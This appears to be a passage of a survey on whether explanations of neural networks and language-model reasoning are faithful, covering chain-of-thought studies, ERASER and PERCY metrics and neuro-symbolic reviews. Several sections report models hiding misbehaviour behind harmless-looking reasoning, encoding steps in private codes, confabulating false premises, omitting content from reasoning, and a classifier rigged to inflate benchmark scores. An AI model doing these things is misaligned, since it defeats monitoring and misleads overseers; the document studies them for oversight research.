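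The test with dots may understate how much the text mattered. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction fell from 89.6% to 65.4% when it had to answer directly, so at least 27% of its correct answers must have changed. The small sample of 50 answers per combination and the different prompts could account for the gap.

Adding w during writing changed answers more often than adding an equally large random direction, especially in the larger models. Adding the random direction also changed many answers, because a badly disrupted model answers at random, which reverses about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions.

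The most striking result is the text that the models wrote when pushed towards a wrong answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

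A high score in the table doesn't prove that the answer was already settled. On an easy question, the network may contain an early signal such as "this is impossible" and still use the text to reach its answer. Steering is stronger evidence, but the researchers added w at every token, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have changed some answers directly. A direct change to the answer wouldn't explain the false statement about Messi, which came before the answer and supported it.

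Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained specifically to reason at length. They had some success reading its answer in advance but little success changing it, so the results for small conventional models may not carry over to such models.

### Reasoning bent towards a first impression

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still partly be a justification for an option it already favoured. Wan and colleagues measured the probability a model gave each option without any reasoning, then compared these probabilities with the reasoning it wrote. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model had strongly favoured one option, its reasoning was shorter, contained fewer arguments against the alternatives, and more often supported that option.

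They also separated errors in the reasoning from errors in the final step. When the model had been confidently wrong at the start, its reasoning usually supported a wrong answer, but the final step followed the reasoning about as well as before. The initial preference had shaped the text but wasn't mentioned in it. An engineer who edited the text would find that it influenced the answer and might wrongly conclude that it was faithful. This evidence is correlational, so another property of the questions could explain part of the pattern.

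### Training a model to justify a given answer

Nobody can be certain how an ordinary model reaches its answers, so Liu and colleagues created models with a known fault. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 examples per task, each with the correct answer in the prompt, to write out the usual reasoning as if it had derived that answer.

They then measured how much the model needed its reasoning:

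necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is that answer's probability when the model has to respond without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.9, necessity is 0.96. If it makes no difference, necessity is zero. During training, necessity fell below its starting level on all three tasks, so the measure detected the fault.

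This was an easy case, however, because the prompt still contained the answer when the researchers measured p₀, so the model only had to copy it. A model that reaches its answer internally would be harder to detect. The formula can also mislead when a model is already confident. Reasoning that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gets a necessity of 0.83, while reasoning that raises it from 0.01 to 0.10 gets only 0.33.

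### Problems that need written steps

Models solve some problems only with written reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose three such tasks: counting the swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating with working days, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The table compares them with tasks from the other two studies.

| Task | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
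|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating string | Qwen3-4B | 18% | 100% |
| Working days | Qwen3-4B | 15% | 93% |
| Largest area | Qwen3-4B | 18% | 92.5% |
| Algebra word problems | OLMo2-7B | 24% | 53% |
| Logical deduction | Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 90% |
| Common-sense physics | Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% |

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps, as a person does with pencil and paper. Qwen3-4B gets 100% with written steps and 18% without them, so those steps are not just an explanation made up afterwards.

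But a model can depend on the text it writes without using the text's apparent meaning. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that models can learn to do hidden computation while writing only dots. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write about an unrelated task while solving the real one, and another to express its steps in a private code. They found this difficult to do without losing accuracy, which suggests that such behaviour is hard for a model of this size to learn.

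Written reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete. A model may need to write out the car's stopping distance, but still be influenced by a remark in the prompt, without mentioning it, when deciding whether 12.1 metres is close enough.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable

A developer who finds objectionable reasoning in a model's text may want to penalise it in training. Because the penalty depends only on what the model writes, the model can avoid it either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it without writing about it. The semantic loss had the same weakness, since a driving network could satisfy it by no longer reporting red lights.

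According to Liu and colleagues, models penalised for "bad thoughts" learned to hide their intent and wrote harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025. Such training makes the text more plausible but less faithful. It also removes evidence of the problem, because a reader who sees only acceptable reasoning can't tell whether the model learned to behave well or to hide its intent.

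The pressure doesn't have to be deliberate. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the usefulness of written reasoning for oversight may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

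### Less need to write, more control over the text

The argument that hard problems require written steps applies to fewer problems as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

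According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study with a wider range of tasks, concludes that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

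OpenAI links this ability to some changes in network design and to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers pursue both for other reasons. If a model can solve a 20-minute problem without writing anything, its written solution may be the calculation itself or a reconstruction, and the difficulty of the problem no longer helps us tell which.

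Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still reported that leading models had little such control, and described this as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though the models struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

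## What the evaluation measures detect

Researchers have proposed many measures for testing explanations, such as rationales written by language models. A system can score perfectly on several of these measures even when its explanations don't reveal the real cause of its decisions, usually because the measures test something other than what people want to know.

### Broken rules and mislabelled concepts

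The violation rate shows how often outputs are forbidden:

violation rate = (1/N) Σ 1{ prediction n breaks at least one rule }

The sum counts the violating predictions among N test inputs. With many rules, small error rates add up. If a network broke each of 243 driving rules independently in 1% of its predictions, it would break at least one rule in 91% of them. The average violation rate can also be low even when the network has a serious fault. In the 1,000 driving scenes used to test the surrogate, the network that ignored pedestrians has a violation rate of only 2% for "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, then stop", but 100% in the scenes where a pedestrian is the only reason to stop.

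When a hard constraint guarantees a violation rate of zero, the rate reveals nothing about the network's computation.

Concept accuracy is the share of predicted concepts that match human labels:

concept accuracy = (1/NK) Σ Σ 1{ predicted concept k for input n = labelled concept k }

Suppose a reasoning shortcut has made a network swap the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian". In 960 of 1,000 test scenes, both are present or both are absent, so the swap makes no difference and concept accuracy is 96%. Accuracy would be 50% on a test set with equal numbers of scenes containing both, neither, only a red light, and only a pedestrian.

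### Deleting the evidence, or everything else

Two widely used measures of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the cited evidence, and m is the probability of the class that the model predicted for x. If the model relied on the evidence, deleting it should lower the probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only the evidence should change the probability little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. The sufficiency measure tests only one altered input, unlike a proof that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

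An attribution scores every word instead of selecting some of them, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the evidence and average the results. The table shows their results for film reviews. "Attention" means the weights a network uses to combine information from different words.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
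|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but LIME did better on both measures of faithfulness. On another dataset, where the task was to judge how two sentences relate, attention scored barely higher than the random baseline on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487).

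The two measures can also disagree. For example, the earlier network gives "stop" a score of 0.05 for an empty road. It adds 0.7 for a red light, brake lights ahead, or both, and 0.2 for a pedestrian, so the score is 0.95 when all three are present.

| Cited evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Red light | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red light and brake lights | 0.70 | 0.20 |

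Comprehensiveness ranks "pedestrian" above "red light" as an explanation, because the brake lights make up for a missing red light, but sufficiency ranks "red light" higher, because it raises the score to 0.75 on its own.

The third measure in the proof by Shanklin and colleagues is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed for attributions:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

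Here I is a change to the input, φ·I is the change in the score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket contains the actual change. Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes the tester tries. In the driving example, SHAP gives the red light, brake lights and pedestrian 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20, while covering one part at a time gives 0, 0 and 0.20. If the tester removes one part at a time, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.08 and the other attribution has zero. If the tester removes all three parts together, the score falls by 0.90. SHAP predicts this exactly, while the other attribution predicts 0.20 and has an infidelity of 0.49.

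Shanklin and colleagues break such measures down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of an explanation can justify some of these choices. They examined a US bank's proposed method for choosing which reasons to list in a loan refusal notice. The method ranks possible notices by the average contribution of the reasons listed. They found that the legal setting supported some of the method's choices and left others open.

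### Predictability and ratings

An explanation should help people predict what a model will do. A tester can show people some explanations, ask them to predict the model's output for new inputs, and calculate

gain = share predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them

The comparison matters because people already have expectations about the car. They might assume that it stops for red lights and pedestrians, and so correctly predict 98% of the network's decisions in the 1,000 scenes. If they relied instead on the surrogate "stop if there is a pedestrian", they would correctly predict only 96%, which is the surrogate's fidelity.

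Testers can measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people how convincing it is or by comparing it with evidence that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues count a cited passage as matching a marked one if more than half of the words covered by either passage are in both. Neither method tests whether the model used the evidence. Hase and Bansal reported in 2020 that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped them anticipate a model's behaviour.

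### Four systems, one set of scenes

The 1,000 scenes contain 480 with a red light and a pedestrian, 480 with neither, and 20 with each alone. Suppose that the car in front brakes in all 520 scenes that call for a stop, and in no others. We can then compare four systems:

- **Masked outputs.** The network detects red lights and pedestrians correctly, but its "stop" output follows the brake lights ahead. A final layer removes any output that breaks the rule, and an engineer cites the rule as the reason for stopping.
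- **Solver with swapped concepts.** A logic program derives "stop" from "red light" and "pedestrian", but the network has learned each concept under the other's name.
- **Surrogate.** The network stops only for red lights, and the surrogate is "stop if there is a pedestrian".
- **Written rationale.** The network stops when the car in front brakes, and writes that it stopped for a red light and a pedestrian.

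The table's sufficiency and comprehensiveness values are for a scene with both a red light and a pedestrian, with "stop" coded as 1 and "go" as 0. The row on predictions assumes that people apply the claimed reason to every scene.

| | Masked outputs | Swapped concepts | Surrogate | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed reason | Red light, pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian |
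| Hidden fact | "Stop" follows brake lights | Concepts are swapped | Only red lights matter | Only brake lights matter |
| Violation rate | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 96% | no concepts | no concepts |
| Sufficiency (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions people predict correctly | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Sounds plausible | yes | yes | yes | yes |

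The solver does well on every measure because its proof cites the right two objects and only confuses which is which. The masked system passes the sufficiency test because the final layer adds "stop" when only the red light and the pedestrian remain in the image, even though the network no longer predicts it. The system fails the comprehensiveness test because it still predicts "stop" from the brake lights after both objects are removed.

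A more informative test changes only the claimed cause and keeps the rest of the scene realistic. An engineer could change the light from red to green in a scene with no pedestrian. The masked system and the system with the written rationale would both still stop, because the car in front is still braking. The solver's car would correctly drive on, but the concept that changed would be "pedestrian". To test the surrogate, the engineer would remove the pedestrian from a scene that also has a red light, and the car would still stop. These edits refute all four explanations, but the engineer would identify the brake lights only by suspecting them and editing them too.

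### PERCY and the "but" sentences

Researchers rarely test whether training with a rule changed the reasons for a network's predictions. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) tested this for sentiment classifiers, using post-inference attributions. It examined sentences that join two clauses, A and B, in the form "A but B", or with "yet", "though" or "while" in place of "but". Clause B should decide the sentiment in sentences with "but" or "yet", and clause A in those with "though" or "while".

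PERCY starts from the weight wᵢ that LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients gives each word. (Integrated gradients adds up a network's gradients on the way from a neutral input to the real one.) A positive weight means that the word pushes the prediction towards "positive". Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022), in *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, a smaller companion study, write each word's contribution as

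wᵢ × p(positive) if wᵢ ≥ 0, or |wᵢ| × p(negative) if wᵢ < 0

and add up the contributions in each clause to get E(A) and E(B). An "A but B" sentence scores 1 if it meets all of these conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- The predicted label is correct.
- E(B) is greater than E(A).
- The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of at most 0.05.

The PERCY score is the average over all sentences. Gupta and colleagues calculated it for 40 classifiers. These combined two types of network, five ways of representing words, training with or without distillation, and word representations that were either fixed or adjusted during training ("fine-tuned"). They used 1,078 film-review sentences with one of these structures, and a sample of 50,000 tweets, about half of which had one. The table shows film-review results for six of the classifiers, all with the same type of network.

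| Word representation | Distillation | Accuracy | PERCY (LIME) | PERCY (SHAP) | PERCY (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | no | 75.4% | 13.4% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| word2vec | yes | 74.3% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| ELMo | no | 81.9% | 22.3% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| ELMo | yes | 82.2% | 24.7% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | no | 98.3% | 22.7% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| SentiBERT | no | 88.1% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 5.9% |

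The highest PERCY score of any classifier on either dataset was 24.7%, and the highest on the tweets was 23.4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that even the best method classifies fewer than a quarter of the sentences on the basis of the right clause. They also found that accuracy and PERCY scores were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of at most 0.15, and warn that accuracy is a misleading sign that a network has learned a rule.

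The eight classifiers that used SentiBERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to sentiment, are much of the reason that accuracy and PERCY scores are only weakly correlated. They combined fairly high accuracy with very low PERCY scores. When recalculated from the published LIME scores for film reviews, the rank correlation is about 0.18 for all 40 classifiers, but about 0.56 without these eight. Some of the accuracy figures are also surprisingly high. One network with fine-tuned ELMo reached 97.5%, whereas Krishna and colleagues measured 86.5% for a similar network on "but" sentences from the same collection of reviews.

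### What a low PERCY score leaves open

A sentence can score 0 for reasons other than the classifier relying on the wrong clause. For the best classifier, 24.7% of sentences scored 1 and 17.8% had the wrong label. The remaining 57.5% had the correct label but failed at least one of the conditions about clauses. The published scores don't separate sentences in which clause A contributed more from those in which clause B contributed more but not significantly.

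The significance condition may exclude many sentences of the second kind. For example, suppose the classifier gives "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" a 0.9 chance of being positive, and LIME gives "thin" a weight of −0.3, "superb" a weight of 0.4, and the other words zero. "Thin" then contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and "superb" contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so clause B contributes twelve times as much as clause A. Neither definition of the score specifies a significance test. With a t-test, the usual way to compare two averages, the p-value for these two groups of four words is about 0.4, so the sentence scores 0. A larger weight for "superb" wouldn't make the difference significant. Even if only one word in clause B had a nonzero weight and all the other words in the sentence had zero, the difference between the averages would always equal its standard error, which is never significant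 at the 5% level.

In other sentences, the label doesn't depend more on clause B than on clause A. One example in *PERCY* is a review calling a film a crass, contrived sequel that "not only fails on its own", but also makes viewers doubt their affection for the original. Both clauses are negative, and the classifier labelled the sentence correctly. The sentence still counts against the classifier because clause A contributed more than clause B.

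Later work by the same group avoids this problem. *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) applies the rule only when the two clauses have opposite sentiments. *MARKS-mech* (Gupta, Robles-Kelly and colleagues) gives "John is good at math but he is best in Physics" as an example where the network should use the whole sentence.

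In "A but B" sentences, clause B can be a poor guide to the overall sentiment even when that sentiment is clear. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each sentence, then repeated their tests on the least ambiguous ones. Projecting predictions towards the "but" rule lowered average accuracy on these sentences.

The attributions may be wrong too. LIME deletes words at random, which can leave a fragment such as "plot thin acting superb". It can also delete "but", which signals the contrast, yet PERCY assigns the weight of "but" to neither clause. Gupta and colleagues argue that their results are robust because LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the classifiers similarly, but the three methods could share the same errors. The three methods' scores for individual sentences must also correlate somewhat, because all three are zero whenever the label is wrong.

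A direct test would replace clause A and leave clause B unchanged. If changing "The plot is thin" to "The plot is gripping" has no effect on the prediction, the classifier did not rely on that difference. *PERCY* reports no test of this kind.

### The missing projection step

The 40 combinations in *PERCY* include distillation but not projection, the step in Hu and colleagues' method that corrects finished predictions to fit the rule. *PERCY* describes projected predictions only as training targets, so the audited networks apparently made their predictions without this step, though Gupta and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

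Projection provided nearly all of the benefit when Krishna and colleagues reran the method. The PERCY scores support the earlier finding that distillation does little, but they don't show how the complete method, with projection, would have scored. Projection relies on the network's separate prediction for clause B, so it would probably have shifted the attributions towards that clause.

Krishna and colleagues reached a similar result about distillation without using attributions. They measured how far projection moved each prediction for an "A but B" sentence, using a distance that is zero when the prediction already agrees with the rule. The average distance was 0.27 for the plain network, 0.26 after distillation, and 0.13 for the network with ELMo. PERCY estimates the influence of each clause rather than agreement with the rule, but it also showed little effect from distillation and a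 larger one from ELMo.

### Testing the measures

Researchers have no list of a trained network's true reasons to check explanations against, so they test explanations and measures in artificial situations where they know at least part of the correct explanation.

The simplest check is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and produce the explanations again. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2018. For some methods, the attributions hardly changed, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned. A text generator that receives only the image and the final answer would also fail, since it would write the same rationale for any network that gave that answer. Passing the check is weak evidence, however, because an attribution can respond to the weights and still rank the inputs wrongly.

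A good measure should usually score a random explanation below a faithful one, and Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that compares measures by this test. The test can rule out a bad measure, but it doesn't establish that a good one measures what the tester wants to know.

Researchers can also plant a reason. The grey squares of Ross and colleagues gave a digit classifier a known misleading clue, and an explanation of that network should have pointed to the squares. Liu and colleagues planted faults in the written reasoning of language models. Besides necessity, which compares answers with and without reasoning, they tested two measures with similar formulas:

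- **Paraphrasability** measures how much less likely the answer becomes when another model rewrites the reasoning in different words. A large drop suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information, as in a private code.
- **Substantivity** measures how much less likely the answer becomes when reasoning about an unrelated task, of the same length, replaces the original. If nothing changes, the model did not need the content of its text.

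Liu and colleagues report that their measures detected the planted faults and distinguished between them. The substantivity test closely resembled the faulty model's training. They had trained that model to answer after reasoning about a different task, and the measure inserts the same kind of text. A model whose relevant-looking reasoning concealed its computation could be harder to detect.

Another approach compares explanations with the effects of changes inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features. In the experiments with a linear classifier, SHAP's scores correlated moderately with the size of each feature's effect (0.26), but not with its direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights predicted direction better (0.41). Agreement on size was higher when the researchers changed features only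 at the last token than at every token.

Studies that compare evaluation measures find that the measures often give conflicting results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues showed that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked best by one is often ranked worst by another. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that the explanations that score best on one measure, the share of important words a tester must delete to reverse a decision, can score worst on sufficiency.

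Disagreement doesn't always mean a measure is faulty. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves a prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. SHAP fails this test in the example with backup brake lights, although its credits are correct by its own definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. That is good practice, but averaging the scores would hide that the measures describe different changes to the input.

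### Inputs with holes in them

Deleting evidence usually creates an input unlike anything in the training data. If an engineer covers a traffic light with a grey rectangle and the probability of "stop" falls, the cause could be the missing light or the rectangle itself. The problem is often worse when measuring sufficiency, because a few words or patches without their surroundings look even less like a normal input.

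One remedy is to retrain the network on inputs with the evidence removed, so that gaps are no longer unusual. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, deletes the features that an attribution ranks highest, retrains the network, and measures how much accuracy falls. But the retrained network may work differently from the original. If someone removed the traffic lights from every training image, a network that had relied on them could learn to use brake lights instead and lose no accuracy. It would then look as if the traffic lights hadn't mattered to the original network.

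Replacing evidence with a realistic alternative avoids retraining. For example, changing a red light to green leaves an ordinary street scene. However, the editing software can alter other details, and the result depends on which replacement is used.

Written explanations are harder to test because they don't select parts of the input. A tester has to decide which pixels or words a sentence refers to before deleting anything. According to the survey, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are unsuitable for such explanations, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes extending both measures to written explanations of answers about images.

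Developers can also exploit the unnatural inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a detector to a classifier to recognise whether the input is a full text, the cited evidence alone, or the text without the evidence. The classifier then gives its usual answers for full texts but different ones for altered texts, which improves the explanations' scores. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. For randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65, so meaningless explanations scored far higher than LIME's had before the manipulation.

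## How constraint satisfaction and explanation get confused

A paper can mislead readers by overstating honest results, even if no one trained a classifier to fool an explanation benchmark. For example, it may show that a network's outputs obey a rule and then present the rule as the reason for those outputs.

### A review of 273 papers

Stan and colleagues sorted 273 papers, published between January 2017 and June 2025, by how they combine symbols with neural networks. Of these, 79 extract rules or similar structures from a trained network, 71 inject them during training, and 123 build them into the model's computation. These proportions may not hold for the whole field, because Stan and colleagues considered only papers from highly ranked journals and conferences, and their software picked 535 of 3,749 candidates partly for being unlike others on the same topic. They kept 262 of those and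 added 11 that experts suggested.

One of their tables lists "explanations as satisfied constraints" as a benefit of injecting rules by adding a rule penalty to the training loss. The same table lists as a limitation that such methods certify compliance "rather than revealing internal causal mechanisms". It cites the same 2019 paper, by Kim and Lee, for both. The two entries are compatible only if an explanation doesn't have to show what caused the output, and someone who reads only the benefits could easily miss that.

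Stan and colleagues also found that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways and rarely test explanations on people. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a review of papers from 2021 and 2022, Michel-Delétie and Sarker (2024) add that researchers generally judge for themselves whether their methods are interpretable. Researchers can therefore call a method explainable without having tested any explanation.

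Methods are also easy to misclassify. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the prediction to change, without changing the trained network. Stan and colleagues originally classified Van Looveren and Klaise's paper on counterfactual explanations as rule injection. They corrected this, attributed it to a coding error, and warned that anyone repeating the review should check for similar errors. The published version lists the paper under rule extraction, which is closer, although a counterfactual is an altered input rather than a rule.

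### Compliance as a reason

The review's table of financial applications lists Xu and colleagues' semantic loss with "constraint satisfaction scores" as its "explanation object". Such a score is a useful measure of how well an output fits a rule, but it doesn't explain why the network produced that output.

A made-up medical rule from the same review shows the difference: if a patient has diabetes and is pregnant, the risk is high. Stan and colleagues suggest that explanations can report whether a prediction satisfies such a rule. But any prediction satisfies the rule if the patient doesn't meet both conditions. For a 70-year-old man, the report will read "satisfied" whether the network labels him high-risk or low-risk. The rule does require a high-risk label for a pregnant patient with diabetes, but the network could have based that label on her age.

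The review is also inconsistent about whether injected rules always hold. In its conclusion, it recommends injection when properties "must hold by construction", but in its deployment advice, it says that a penalty reduces violations without ruling them out. A developer who read only the conclusion might therefore rely on the semantic loss to enforce a safety rule.

### Extracted rules as guarantees

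The review also gives the made-up rule "if age is over 60 and the patient smokes, then risk is high". Stan and colleagues call this condition "sufficient for the predicted label". But they define extraction as finding a readable model that approximates the network, so the condition may be sufficient only in that model.

Suppose the extracted rules agree with the network for 950 of 1,000 patients, and one rule labels all 100 smokers over 60 high-risk. All 50 disagreements could fall within that group, in which case the network would label half of the group low-risk. A clinic that took the rule as a guarantee might stop checking smokers over 60 by hand, assuming the network flags them all. A high fidelity score does not prove that a condition is sufficient for the network's prediction, though a solver sometimes can.

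The example is deliberately simplified, and the review warns elsewhere that extracted rules can diverge from the network's behavior. Still, "sufficient" has an exact meaning in work on formal explanations, and a reader who knows that meaning would expect a proof.

### Chains of thought as interpretability

A third error is to treat a plausible path to the answer as the path the model took. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, including R1-Omni, a model that recognises emotions in video and has the word "explainable" in its paper's title. Barez and colleagues observe that such a model may get this label because reinforcement learning has taught it to write coherent reasoning. But coherent reasoning doesn't establish that the steps affected the answer.

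Barez and colleagues also tried to count such claims. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints on chain of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify them. It found that 244 used chain of thought in their own model or dataset and presented it as a way to make models interpretable. A further 34 called it interpretable without making it a main feature of their work. The claim was more common in some high-stakes fields:

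| Field | Papers on chain of thought | Papers claiming interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 244 | 24% |
| Medicine | 42 | 16 | 38% |
| Autonomous systems | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Law | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Four legal papers are too few to conclude anything. The other figures are also rough, because GPT-4o received only four passages from each paper, and its prompt began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable, which could have raised or lowered the count. The figures also count claims, whether or not they are mistaken, so a paper that carefully tested whether its model's text influenced the answers counts the same as one that assumed it did.

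Their definition of faithfulness introduces a different confusion, because it requires the written reasoning to be correct as well as to reflect how the model reached its decision. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question about prime numbers and writes that this is its method. The method is unsound, so the text would fail their definition, but it would be an accurate explanation and very useful to a developer.

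### Better scores as evidence of rules

The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* warned about confusing rule-guided and post-inference methods, but it makes a different mistake when it compares two systems that find relations between people, places and organisations in documents. JMLR, which learns logical rules, scored much higher than DocRE-CLiP, a black box, on one benchmark and about the same on others. The survey says these results highlight "the advantages of rule-based reasoning".

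The score doesn't show that the rules were responsible, because the two systems differ in other ways. JMLR also joins its rules to a neural model through residual connections, which normally add a component's input directly to its output, so part of each prediction may bypass the rules.

A fairer comparison would switch off the rules in JMLR and leave everything else unchanged, as Wang, Ma and colleagues did with their graph network. The results of *PERCY* are another reason not to conclude from a model's accuracy that it uses the rules.

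### Methods that fit neither family

The two families don't cover every method. The largest group in the review, the 123 papers that build symbols into the computation, includes systems like DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog's rules restrict the answer, as in a rule-guided method, but they also calculate it, so nobody has to reconstruct that part of the reasoning afterwards. The graph network of Wang, Ma and colleagues belongs to both families. A chain of thought fits neither, because the model writes it before the answer and no explicit rule restricts the answer.

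Sufficient reasons are a problem for the definition of post-inference methods. A solver finds them after the prediction, but it also proves that they are sufficient, so "plausible" is too weak a description.

The survey's contrast mixes up when an account appears with how well the evidence supports it. A solver's proof comes after the prediction and is certain, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and may be misleading. The contrast is a good warning against mistaking rule enforcement for reconstruction, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a particular account.

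Broader labels make this confusion worse. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" for three abilities: proving that a system follows a rule, recording how it reached a decision, and correcting it. The survey defines these separately but includes any study that addresses at least one. A system could therefore count as auditable because it never breaks a rule, even if nobody can find out how it decides.

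### Building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument for interpretable models would avoid many of these errors, because the model and its explanation would be the same thing. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with her that post-inference explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli instead proposes putting a Bayesian network, a graph of named variables linked by probabilities, in charge of the decision. For an application for state benefits, it would work like this:

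1. Experts choose the variables, such as income, residency and employment status, and specify how they affect eligibility.
2. A language model reads the application and proposes a value for each variable.
3. The Bayesian network checks whether the values are consistent. If they aren't, it sends a question back to the language model.
4. Once the values are consistent, the network calculates the probability that the applicant is eligible.
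5. A language model puts the result into plain language, and the system keeps a record of the calculation for appeals.

Applicants could then challenge a particular value or link. Leonelli argues that if they challenged an explanation from LIME or SHAP, they would be challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself.

This design has not been tested, and Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables its most uncertain part. If the language model records a casual worker as unemployed, the network will calculate correctly from a false premise. The consistency check could even introduce errors, because a language model that has to resolve a conflict may change the value it had right. The plain-language summary at the end may also misdescribe the calculation, so an appeal should rely on the record.

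Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a working system whose concept layer lets users strengthen or suppress a concept and see the output change. Because the model is trained to fill in masked words, researchers can test explanations by removing evidence from a text without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Madsen and colleagues found that the penalty from the concept layer did not grow as they increased training computation a thousandfold. Applying this finding to the largest models is an extrapolation.

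The main argument for post-inference methods is that they work with almost any model, including accurate ones already in use. Critics say such explanations mislead people. According to Michel-Delétie and Sarker, Gilpin and colleagues replied that developers should clearly state the explanations' limitations.

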